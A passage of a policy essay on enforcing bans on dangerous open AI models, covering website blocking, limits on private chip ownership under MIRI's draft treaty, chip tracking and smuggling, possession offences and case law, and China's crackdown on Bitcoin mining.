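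In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), Russia had blocked a site about electronic publishing because it shared an address with a collection of stories about cannabis. The court again found a violation, because Russian law let officials block an address without checking who else used it, and the owner received no notice and had no effective way to complain. The same day, in *Engels v. Russia*, the court ruled against an order to delete a page about tools for getting around filters. It reasoned that such tools have many lawful uses, and compared suppressing information about them to restricting photocopiers because somebody might copy extremist leaflets. The *Engels* ruling would make it hard for a European government to ban general guides to running open models on the ground that they help people use a forbidden model.

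These tests have to be enforced in court, where a challenge can fail for lack of evidence. In March 2025, the Barcelona court that had authorized LALIGA's blocks rejected a challenge from Cloudflare and a group of security researchers, finding that they hadn't proved any harm. OONI's measurements came more than a year later.

Blocking also tends to spread. In February 2026, LALIGA and its broadcasting partner reportedly obtained orders requiring two VPN companies, NordVPN and Proton VPN, to block 16 sites for users in Spain. Both companies said they had no advance notice of the proceedings. OONI found that the provider Digi had intercepted encrypted connections to 7,334 addresses with a false certificate. The certificate was invalid, so a properly working browser would have warned the user and stopped. Still, Spain began by blocking football streams and ended up with a provider tampering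 with encrypted traffic. A government trying to stop something far more dangerous would be under more pressure to go further.

### Casual and determined users

Filters work best on people who aren't very interested in what is blocked. People are often too busy or indifferent to get around even a weak filter until they learn that it blocks something they want. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing the Great Firewall and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never activated the tool, and access alone did little to make the others read forbidden news. Students did start reading it after the researchers temporarily encouraged them to, and they kept reading after the encouragement ended.

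Blocking the large foreign hubs would therefore stop many people who might try a banned model out of curiosity, such as a teenager who has seen a video about it or an office worker who wants a chatbot that refuses less. This would help if the danger came from large numbers of careless users, as it does with fake nude pictures. News coverage of the ban would weaken the effect, because people would learn that the model exists and that the government fears it.

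Someone planning a serious crime has a reason to get around a filter. To stop them, the filter would have to cover every foreign host and every private connection to another country, and internet providers would have to inspect the traffic. Even China, which controls its networks far more tightly than any democracy, doesn't prevent companies and skilled users from reaching blocked sites.

A filter would be even less effective against research papers. The papers that worry MIRI matter because a few skilled researchers might build on them, and those researchers know one another, speak at the same conferences and can email a 2 MB file. France and Britain have made internet providers block Sci-Hub, a site with pirated copies of tens of millions of papers, but it has kept reappearing under new domain names. A reader who understands a new training method can also explain it to a colleague in conversation.

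Large models are the most promising target for filtering, because they take hours to download and few people can store or run them. A filter would most easily miss models small enough to run at home. A 4 GB model fits on a cheap memory stick, which people can hand to each other without an internet provider detecting it.

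## Limiting the chips that private persons may own

Anyone who gets a forbidden model past the filters still needs a machine to run it, and training a new model takes many machines. Chips are easier to control than files, because nobody can copy a chip at home and a handful of companies make nearly all the powerful ones. Some proposals would therefore limit how much computing power a private person may own.

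### The proposed limits

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of eight unmonitored H100s in *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on their book's website. They don't claim to know that a ninth chip would be dangerous, because they think nobody knows how much computing power is too much. They would rather set the limit too low and keep a few people from pursuing an interesting project than set it too high, in which case they expect everyone to die. Nine H100s cost at least $270,000, so hardly anybody would notice the rule today.

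This argument supports a limit of four chips, or even one, equally well. Someone convinced that superhuman AI would kill everyone can always justify a lower number. In practice, the lower bound has to depend on how many people the rule would hurt, and that number will grow as chips get cheaper.

MIRI's draft treaty allows 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have very fast connections to each other, or work on the same job. A bigger cluster would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues wouldn't take the chips away from their owners, but a university lab with three eight-chip servers might have to move them to a monitored data center and use them remotely. The draft also limits training:

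| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and expected FLOP, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit training operations instead because inspectors can count them.

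In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes a much looser cap, starting at 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand times MIRI's limit and about twice Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. Developers would have to report training above 10^25 FLOP, or models running at more than 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of 1,000 H100s. No hobbyist comes near either reporting threshold. Aguirre relies on liability and licensing to control weaker systems and wants the cap as a backstop against superintelligence, while MIRI wants to stop progress well before then.

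### How long training would take on 16 chips

MIRI's chip limit and training limits are meant to fit together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. In training, perhaps 40 percent of that does useful work, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another:

16 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

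10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds ≈ 5 years

Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and that half the capacity does useful work. With eight chips, all these times double.

The owner of a legal cluster could train a model past the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. Normally nobody would train for that long, because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. Under a worldwide halt it might not be, but the owner would have to keep the training secret for years, which would give the authorities plenty of time to hear about it.

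### How quickly the training requirement falls

Those times are for today's methods and will shrink as researchers find better ones. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

| Years from now | If the computation falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
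| 2 | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 10 weeks | 8 days |
| 5 | 1 week | 6 hours |

The threefold figure, which MIRI uses, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They examined how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and found that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The plausible range was five to 14 months, or a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other colleagues put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated a yearly fall of about sixfold. The second study is more recent, and benchmarks of reasoning and coding are closer than text prediction to the abilities that governments fear.

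Single comparisons can suggest a much faster fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index about six months later, with roughly a tenth of the estimated training compute. That implies a fall of over a hundredfold a year, which is hard to attribute to better methods alone. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved a lot of computation by training on stronger models' outputs.

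Evidence also suggests that small runs benefit less. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues reran experiments with older and newer methods. They concluded that most of the measured gains came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, above all the transformer, and that progress on small models had been far slower than people assumed. Sixfold is therefore the better estimate for leading companies. Someone with 16 chips probably shouldn't count on it, though a cautious government would still have to plan for it.

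What would that mean for the chip limit? To keep the banned level of ability five years away, the government would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improve. After two years it would be:

16 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.8 H100-equivalents, or 16 ÷ 6² ≈ 0.4

A top gaming card from 2025 counts as about 0.4 H100-equivalents. The limit would fall to a single such card in two years at the faster rate and in a little over three at the slower rate.

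Even a limit that never changed would affect more people over time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing power falls 30 percent a year. If that continues, 16 H100-equivalents will cost about $84,000 in five years and $14,000 in ten. Aguirre concedes that any fixed limit will cover smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually individual graphics cards. Reaching MIRI's limit already costs less than $500,000, because gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as H100s. A collection of them could reach it for roughly $80,000 to $170,000.

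### Registration and inspection

New data center chips are fairly easy to track. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Within 120 days, every country would submit a register of its clusters, with the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before any chip was moved, and an owner would need a certificate of destruction to throw away a broken one.

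Plan A has similar rules for factories, buyers and data centers, and anyone reselling chips would need permission. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies also have to register and accept inspections. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and have outside laboratories test their chips' performance, and that hardly anyone noticed. The comparison with medicines is fair for factories and big companies, but a chip, unlike a pill, can be used for years and resold many times, so a register of chips also has to track private resales.

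MIRI's draft is lenient about chips held outside clusters. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to notice sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but they would not register each chip. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain once officials have cataloged the clusters.

Smaller existing clusters are harder to find. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce. The authorities would depend mostly on sales records and informers to find a private cluster of 20 chips.

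*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), grades the readiness of various controls as "high" if they face no technical obstacles, "medium" if they need significant work, and "low" if they lack even a working prototype.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking shipments through makers and dealers | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centers | High |
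| Moving chips into declared data centers | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Chips that enforce limits on their use | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

The measures that are ready today work on companies with buildings and accounts, but most of those that would control chips in private homes don't exist yet.

### Controls built into the chip

The simplest built-in control is a location check. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

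200,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The owner can delay the chip's reply to the server but can't make the reply arrive sooner, so the owner can't make the chip seem closer to the server than it is. But someone who extracts the chip's secret key can use another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. If Foster is right, Barnett and colleagues' low grade for location checks is too pessimistic,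 or at least out of date.

The Chip Security Act would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a location check or only "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move the chips first. In November, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defense act. The bill covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would give the government no information about private clusters in the United States.

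A location check is also a poor way to enforce a limit on private ownership. It can show that a chip sold to a Texan isn't in China, but not whether 16 or 17 chips are running in the same room. Two other controls on Aguirre's list would help more. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. Or it could stop working after a set number of operations unless the authorities renewed its license. Phones already use similar technology to block unapproved software and to make stolen phones unusable.

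Aguirre writes that current AI chips contain the hardware needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and then the new chips have to replace the old ones. Retrofitting might take a year or two if officials already know where the chips are, but someone hiding chips can refuse the software update. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A is meant to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, but according to its own assessment, many of the systems needed to verify this don't exist.

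### Chips that reached China anyway

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China provide the best evidence of how well governments can track them. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). If the charges are true, that would be up to about 60,000 chips at $40,000 each, or nearly 4,000 clusters of the size MIRI would allow. The total number of chips smuggled to China is very uncertain. For 2024, the think tank CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with 140,000 as its middle estimate.

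Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to deny that the company's chips were being diverted. On December 1, 2026, House committees questioned him for 11 hours, and he admitted that some chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). His defense is that Nvidia didn't know. The admission was fairly weak. Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny it, according to *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026), whose headline overstates what he said. Two days later, senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

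If Nvidia really didn't know where its chips were going, a seller's records are little help in tracing a chip after the first sale. If it did know, sellers can't be trusted to check. Either way, registration needs inspections to back it up. A limit on private ownership is also harder to enforce than an export ban, because smugglers have to get crates of servers across a border, whereas a hobbyist can buy a chip over the limit from another hobbyist in the same town.

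### Running a model on the permitted chips

Even perfect enforcement would leave a large gap, because the limits are meant to prevent training. A finished model mainly needs memory, and eight H100s have plenty:

8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

Someone who obeyed the strictest of these limits could run a trillion-parameter model at home. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 500 GB, which leaves 140 GB of the permitted memory for the text it is processing. MIRI's limit of 16 chips allows 1,280 GB. That isn't quite enough for Kimi K3 at 4 bits, but the model would fit at 3 bits, with some loss of quality.

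The owner could also run many copies of an agent at once. Producing one word fragment takes about two operations for each weight that the model uses, and the largest models typically use only a small part of their weights at a time. Take a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion of them, and assume that only 4 percent of the chips' capacity does useful work, a tenth of the figure for training:

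8 × 10^15 × 0.04 ÷ (2 × 32 × 10^9) = 5,000 fragments per second

Eight chips are enough to run a hundred agents, each writing faster than anybody can read, so a limit of eight would do little to restrict someone who wants to break into computers.

Counting chips by speed makes the gap wider, because some slow machines have a lot of memory. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. It does roughly 3 percent as many operations a second as an H100, so MIRI's limit on speed would let one person own hundreds of them. Two can hold the trillion-parameter model, though they would run it much more slowly than the H100s. Adding a limit on memory would prevent a person from owning hundreds of Mac Studios, but if the limit were 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, it would still allow two.

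Scher and colleagues know that their limits don't stop inference. They want a halt before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run, because controlling inference would take more invasive measures. They accept that people will keep using existing open models, so the draft bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train older models further. That much computation would take 16 H100s about six months.

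That rule doesn't prevent people from removing safeguards, however. Doing this to a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. At a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, $3,000 pays for 1,500 hours:

1,500 × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^21 FLOP

Monitoring would begin only at five times this amount. A chip limit can do a lot to keep private people from training dangerous models, but very little to keep them from misusing models that others have published.

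### Gaming computers, laptops and phones

If a government lowered the limit to close the gap, the limit would soon cover ordinary computers. A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold a model of about 60 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, and Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card match the leading ones within a year. To stop people from running them, the government would have to restrict gaming cards. A limit strict enough to stop an 8-billion-parameter model would cover most laptops.

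For training, consumer hardware is further behind, and the gap may be growing. IAPS estimated that data center chips trained large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and expected the ratio to reach five by 2035. Nvidia has a commercial reason to preserve the gap, since it earns more from data center chips. It has reduced some gaming cards' AI performance, and its software license forbids using them in data centers. Chinese workshops have got around such limits by rebuilding gaming cards with more memory so that they work better for AI.

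Plan A would not restrict today's phones and laptops, because a secret training run would need too many of them. It would limit consumer hardware only if world production were on course to roughly double. Alexander expects that in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, or earlier if AGI sets off an economic boom. One option is cap and trade, in which the government fixes the total number of devices and manufacturers buy and sell permits to make them. Laptops would cost more, which would hurt poor people most.

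The other option is to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, and allow unlimited production. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of chips that can only do inference as medium. Such chips are hard to design because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

A limit of this kind has failed before. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that halved its speed when it detected that its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that gamers could get cards at a normal price. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 outside programmers had fully unlocked later cards with a similar limit. A better design might hold up longer, but the people attacking it would have more to gain than cryptocurrency miners did. Even a chip that nobody could use for training would run any downloaded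 model that fit in its memory, so Plan A's redesign guards against secret training but doesn't address misuse.

If training keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and add that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". They conclude that governments must restrict research instead.

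The conclusion follows if superhuman AI must not be built and nothing else would stop it. But the research ban has to succeed everywhere and for as long as the danger lasts, because a method for training dangerous AI on one gaming card would defeat any chip limit that lets people own such a card. The research ban also comes too late for models people have already downloaded. A government that considers those too dangerous would have to ban keeping or running them at home.

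## Banning possession and use at home

A possession offense makes it a crime to have a forbidden thing, whatever the holder does with it. Most plans for restricting AI avoid creating one. Such an offense lets the police act before anybody gets hurt. Possession is also easier to prove than use, because running a model at home leaves little evidence but the file stays on the drive, and it is much easier to prove than a plan to commit a crime. But the law also makes criminals of people who never meant any harm.

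### What the law has to define

Lawmakers could list the forbidden models by name, as drug laws list substances, so that anyone could check whether their model is banned. But people can fine-tune or merge a listed model, so the law would have to cover derived models too. Alternatively, lawmakers could ban any model with a given ability, such as designing a pathogen. That would cover altered copies, but someone who uses a model to translate letters has no idea whether a laboratory could use it to design a pathogen. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and a ban by ability would invite that challenge.

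The law must also specify what the owner has to know. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police had found a rifle that had been altered so it could fire automatically, which made it an illegal machine gun. Its owner said it had never fired that way for him. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because so many Americans own guns innocently. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor would probably have to prove that a person knew their file was a listed model or came from one. That would be easy if the person downloaded Kimi K3 by name, but hard if they installed an app with an unlabeled model inside.

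The ban would need exceptions. Police, testing laboratories and network defenders need to hold dangerous models to study them. Someone who receives a file without asking for it needs time to delete it, and an internet provider shouldn't be guilty because a customer's download passed through its machines.

### Britain's ban on abuse-image generators

Offenders have been fine-tuning ordinary image models on images of child sexual abuse, or on photos of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the abuse images were already illegal but the models weren't. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

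Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which is anything "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images or for helping to create them. The definition covers programs, electronic information and online services, so it clearly includes model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the owner made any images. The owner has a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was, or that they received it unasked and didn't keep it unreasonably long. There are also defenses for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom, and protections for internet companies that only carry a file or promptly delete it.

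The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but section 72 takes effect only on a date that a minister sets. In July, the official text still listed the section as not in force.

The words "made or adapted" make the offense narrow. A general image model can produce forbidden pictures, but its developer didn't make it for that purpose, and according to the factsheet, the offense won't criminalize AI developers. Britain's restrictions on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of people, are less extensive. The Home Office's police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), concerns people who make or supply the tools.

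### Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed investors, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which would ban importing AI technology or intellectual property produced in China. Anyone who willfully broke the ban would face the criminal penalties of export control law. According to 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both.

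The bill's definitions are very broad. The ban covers any technology that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and AI includes any automated system that uses computation to help make decisions or collect data, which, read literally, includes a thermostat. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill would damage American technical dominance. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and wtfvote.us' page on the bill lists no action since.

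| | British offense | Hawley's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Making, possessing or supplying | Importing or exporting |
| Forbidden thing | A tool made or adapted for abuse images | Any AI technology produced in China |
| Knowledge | The owner must prove ignorance | The prosecutor must prove willfulness |
| Copies already in the country | Illegal once the section is in force | Not covered by the import ban |
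| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 20 years |

Hawley's bill is the closest Congress has come to punishing people for getting a general model. It isn't strictly a possession offense, since a person who already had DeepSeek's weights could keep them. The bill also shows the problem with basing a ban on a model's country of origin, since it would outlaw a harmless Chinese translation model but allow an American model that could design a virus.

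Nearly everyone who keeps a tool made for abuse images wants it for that purpose, so convicting people for possession alone punishes few innocent people, and making owners prove ignorance seems tolerable. But most people who keep Kimi K3 want help with programming. If one owner in a thousand is dangerous, a ban on possession makes criminals of the 999 who are harmless.

A government could copy the British approach by banning only versions that somebody has adapted for attacks, for example by training a model on malicious software. This would spare the original model and its ordinary users. But a general model that is good at programming is usually good at hacking too, without any adaptation, so the most capable hacking models would stay legal.

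### Copies downloaded before the ban

Millions of people could legally own a model on the day a government bans it. Britain dealt with this problem in November 2026, when possessing certain kinds of violent and incest pornography became a crime, as IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reported. The Ministry of Justice's guidance on the new offenses, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that "possession is a continuing act", so anyone who already had such an image had to delete it permanently before November 6. The ministry published this advice three weeks before the deadline. The law doesn't define possession, but the ministry thinks it generally includes files in a personal cloud account.

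American law allows the same approach. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally for his own use before the state banned possession. The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, but keeping the liquor after the ban was a new act.

Getting people to comply is harder. In 2018, the US government banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. It estimated that Americans owned between 280,000 and 520,000. Shortly after the deadline, the agency enforcing the ban had received only several hundred, and nobody knows how many owners destroyed theirs. (The Supreme Court threw out the ban in 2024 because the agency had no authority to impose it.) Australia had more success in 1996 by paying people for about 650,000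 guns, but a buyback wouldn't work for AI models because the seller can keep a copy of the file.

Lawmakers could instead exempt old copies and ban only new downloads. This would protect existing owners, but the police would have to prove when each person got the file, and dates on a computer are easy to change. A deadline for deleting old copies would make prosecution simpler, but it would also criminalize anyone who forgot about an old backup drive, unless the law required that the owner knew the file was still there.

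### The right to private possession

American judges have sometimes protected people who keep at home what they couldn't lawfully sell. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films that police had found in his house. Georgia had argued that it needed to ban possession because a ban on distribution was too hard to enforce. The Court rejected that argument, which is also the main argument for banning people from keeping AI models at home once hosting them is banned.

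*Stanley* has limits that would help the government. The Court said states could still ban possession of drugs, guns and stolen goods, and that there might be compelling reasons to ban private possession of material that could injure the United States. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it upheld a ban on possessing child pornography because Ohio wanted to destroy the market for such pictures to protect the children in them, and wasn't trying to control its citizens' thoughts.

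In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge that a man had possessed obscene AI-generated pictures of children at home. Other charges remained, and the government appealed. Pictures are easier to call expression than model weights are. A ban on a model that can break into computers would probably survive *Stanley*, because such a model is more like a gun than a film, but a ban on a model that merely gives offensive answers probably wouldn't.

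Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Any interference must pass the same test of legality and necessity as a restriction on speech, so a search must be proportionate to the offense. In *Buck v. Germany* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had acted disproportionately when they searched a man's home and business because his son was suspected of speeding. European judges might accept a search for a model that helps people make pathogens but reject one for a model that only exceeds a size limit.

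### Download and payment records

The Fourth Amendment normally requires American police to get a warrant before they search a home. A judge will issue one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. So the police have to find a suspect by other means before they can look at anyone's drive.

A model hub's records are the best place to start, because they show which account downloaded which file. For decades, American courts held that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court limited this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It ruled that the government had needed a warrant to get 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations from his phone companies, because the records showed almost everywhere he had been. The Court left the rule in place for ordinary business records, and lower courts have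 since let police identify an internet user from an IP address without a warrant. Records of a few downloads are more like ordinary business records than like four months of movements, so police could probably get them with a court order or subpoena instead of a warrant.

A suspect could argue that download records deserve more protection because they reveal what someone reads. In 2002, Colorado's highest court refused to let police use a warrant to find out who had bought two books on making illegal drugs from the Tattered Cover bookstore. The court relied partly on the state's constitution, so other states needn't follow the ruling. European law is stricter about internet records. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), police had identified a man who shared child pornography after asking his internet provider, without a court order, who was using a certain IP address. The European Court of Human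 Rights found a violation of Article 8, which protects private life.

Old download records are also weak evidence that someone is breaking the law now. A person who legally downloaded a model a year before the ban may have deleted it a week later. If the police searched the home of everyone in those records, they would mostly be searching the homes of people who had done nothing illegal.

Payment records help less because open models are free. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to keep bank records private, though Congress later added some statutory protection. The police could therefore find people who had bought expensive chips. Someone with eight H100s would stand out, but owners of gaming cards wouldn't. If 10 million people in a country owned a powerful card and 20,000 of them kept a banned model, only one owner in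 500 would be breaking the law.

### Electricity and heat

In 1992, federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps at his home in Oregon. They pointed a heat camera at the house from the street and saw that part of it was unusually warm. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and required a warrant, because the camera revealed what was happening inside a home and wasn't something the public generally used. Eight H100s running at full power produce as much heat as about seven small electric heaters, but police would need a warrant to use a heat camera to look for them in a home.

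Electricity meters can reveal much the same thing. The city of Naperville, Illinois, ran its own electric utility and installed meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes, and a group of residents sued. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that collecting this data was a search, because the pattern shows when people are home and what appliances they use. It allowed the program because the city was running a power grid, not looking for criminals. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easy access. A program that used meter data to find hidden AI servers would be looking for lawbreakers, so it would be harder to justify on those grounds.

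The table shows how much electricity different machines would use in a month. An average American home uses about 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

| Machine | Power | Daily use | kWh per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 10 kW | 24 hours | 7,200 |
| Bitcoin mining machine | 3.25 kW | 24 hours | 2,340 |
| Gaming computer running a model | 0.5 kW | 1 hour | 15 |
| Laptop running a small model | 0.05 kW | 1 hour | 1.5 |

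A utility would easily notice the server if it ran constantly, but it can't pick out the gaming computer, which uses the same power whether its owner is running a model or playing a game.

Even a search limited to heavy electricity users catches many innocent people. Over about a decade, Sacramento's utility gave police looking for cannabis growers more than 33,000 tips about customers with high electricity use. In November 2025, a California judge ruled that these sweeps of all customers' data broke state law.

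### Informants and seized devices

The police learn about many hidden things because somebody tells them. A roommate, former partner or repair technician might see a banned model on a computer, and people boast online. American law gives suspects little protection against informants. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that a person who confides in an informant takes the risk of being reported. But an anonymous tip isn't automatically enough for a warrant. Under *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), a judge considers all the circumstances, including whether the police have confirmed any details. A tip about a file is hard to confirm because the file doesn't change how the computer looks from outside.

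Informants are probably most useful against groups, since every additional member could report the others. They are no help against someone who works alone and tells no one. Rewards would bring in more tips, including false ones from people with a grudge.

Police also find illegal files on devices they seized for other reasons. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that police normally need a warrant to search the phone of a person they have arrested. At the border, American officers can look through a traveler's phone without one. Britain's new act lets border officers demand that a traveler unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it holds child abuse images. The factsheet describes a scan that takes about 15 seconds and looks only for files in a police database. This is less intrusive than a manual search because the officer doesn't browse through private photos. Like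 the file matching on model hubs, the scan would catch only exact copies of a banned model, unless it also reported every large file.

Encryption may prevent police from searching a drive. British law lets the authorities demand a password and imprison people who refuse. In the United States, state courts disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers passwords. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2019 that it does, but New Jersey's ordered a suspect to reveal his passcodes in 2020. In much of the country, police might legally seize a drive and still be unable to find out whether it contains a banned model.

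### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a real test of such a ban. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers day and night to process transactions and earn new coins. The Chinese government announced the crackdown in May 2021, and provinces soon ordered mines to close. Inner Mongolia opened a telephone line for informants. A national notice in September confirmed the ban.

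The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center, has estimated each country's share of world mining. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and divide the earnings. Several large pools told the center where their members' internet connections appeared to come from. The figure for 2025 comes from the mining data site Hashrate Index, which uses different methods.

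| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figure of zero can't be right, because miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in one month. Many must have stayed in China and made their connections appear to come from abroad, as the Cambridge researchers also thought. But the shutdown was also real. The whole network's computing power fell by roughly half between May and early July. Anyone can estimate that power from how quickly the network processes blocks of transactions, so miners can't hide a drop by faking their locations.

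The ban cut China's share by more than half within a year, mostly by driving large mines abroad, but it left a big illegal industry. The later decline in share is misleading because the worldwide network had grown so much by 2025 that China's 14 percent represented more computing power than the country had before the ban. Newer machines do more work with the same electricity, however.

Cryptocurrency miners should have been much easier to catch than people who use a model at home. Mining machines are loud, run constantly and have to stay in contact with the network for their owners to get paid, while a person can run a model for an hour with the internet switched off. If China couldn't find all the miners despite its control of the internet and the power companies, no democracy will find most private copies of a model.

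The comparison is imperfect, however, because mining is profitable and some local officials gained from selling surplus electricity to miners. A hobbyist earns nothing by keeping a banned model and may delete it as soon as there is any risk of prison.

### The right to compute

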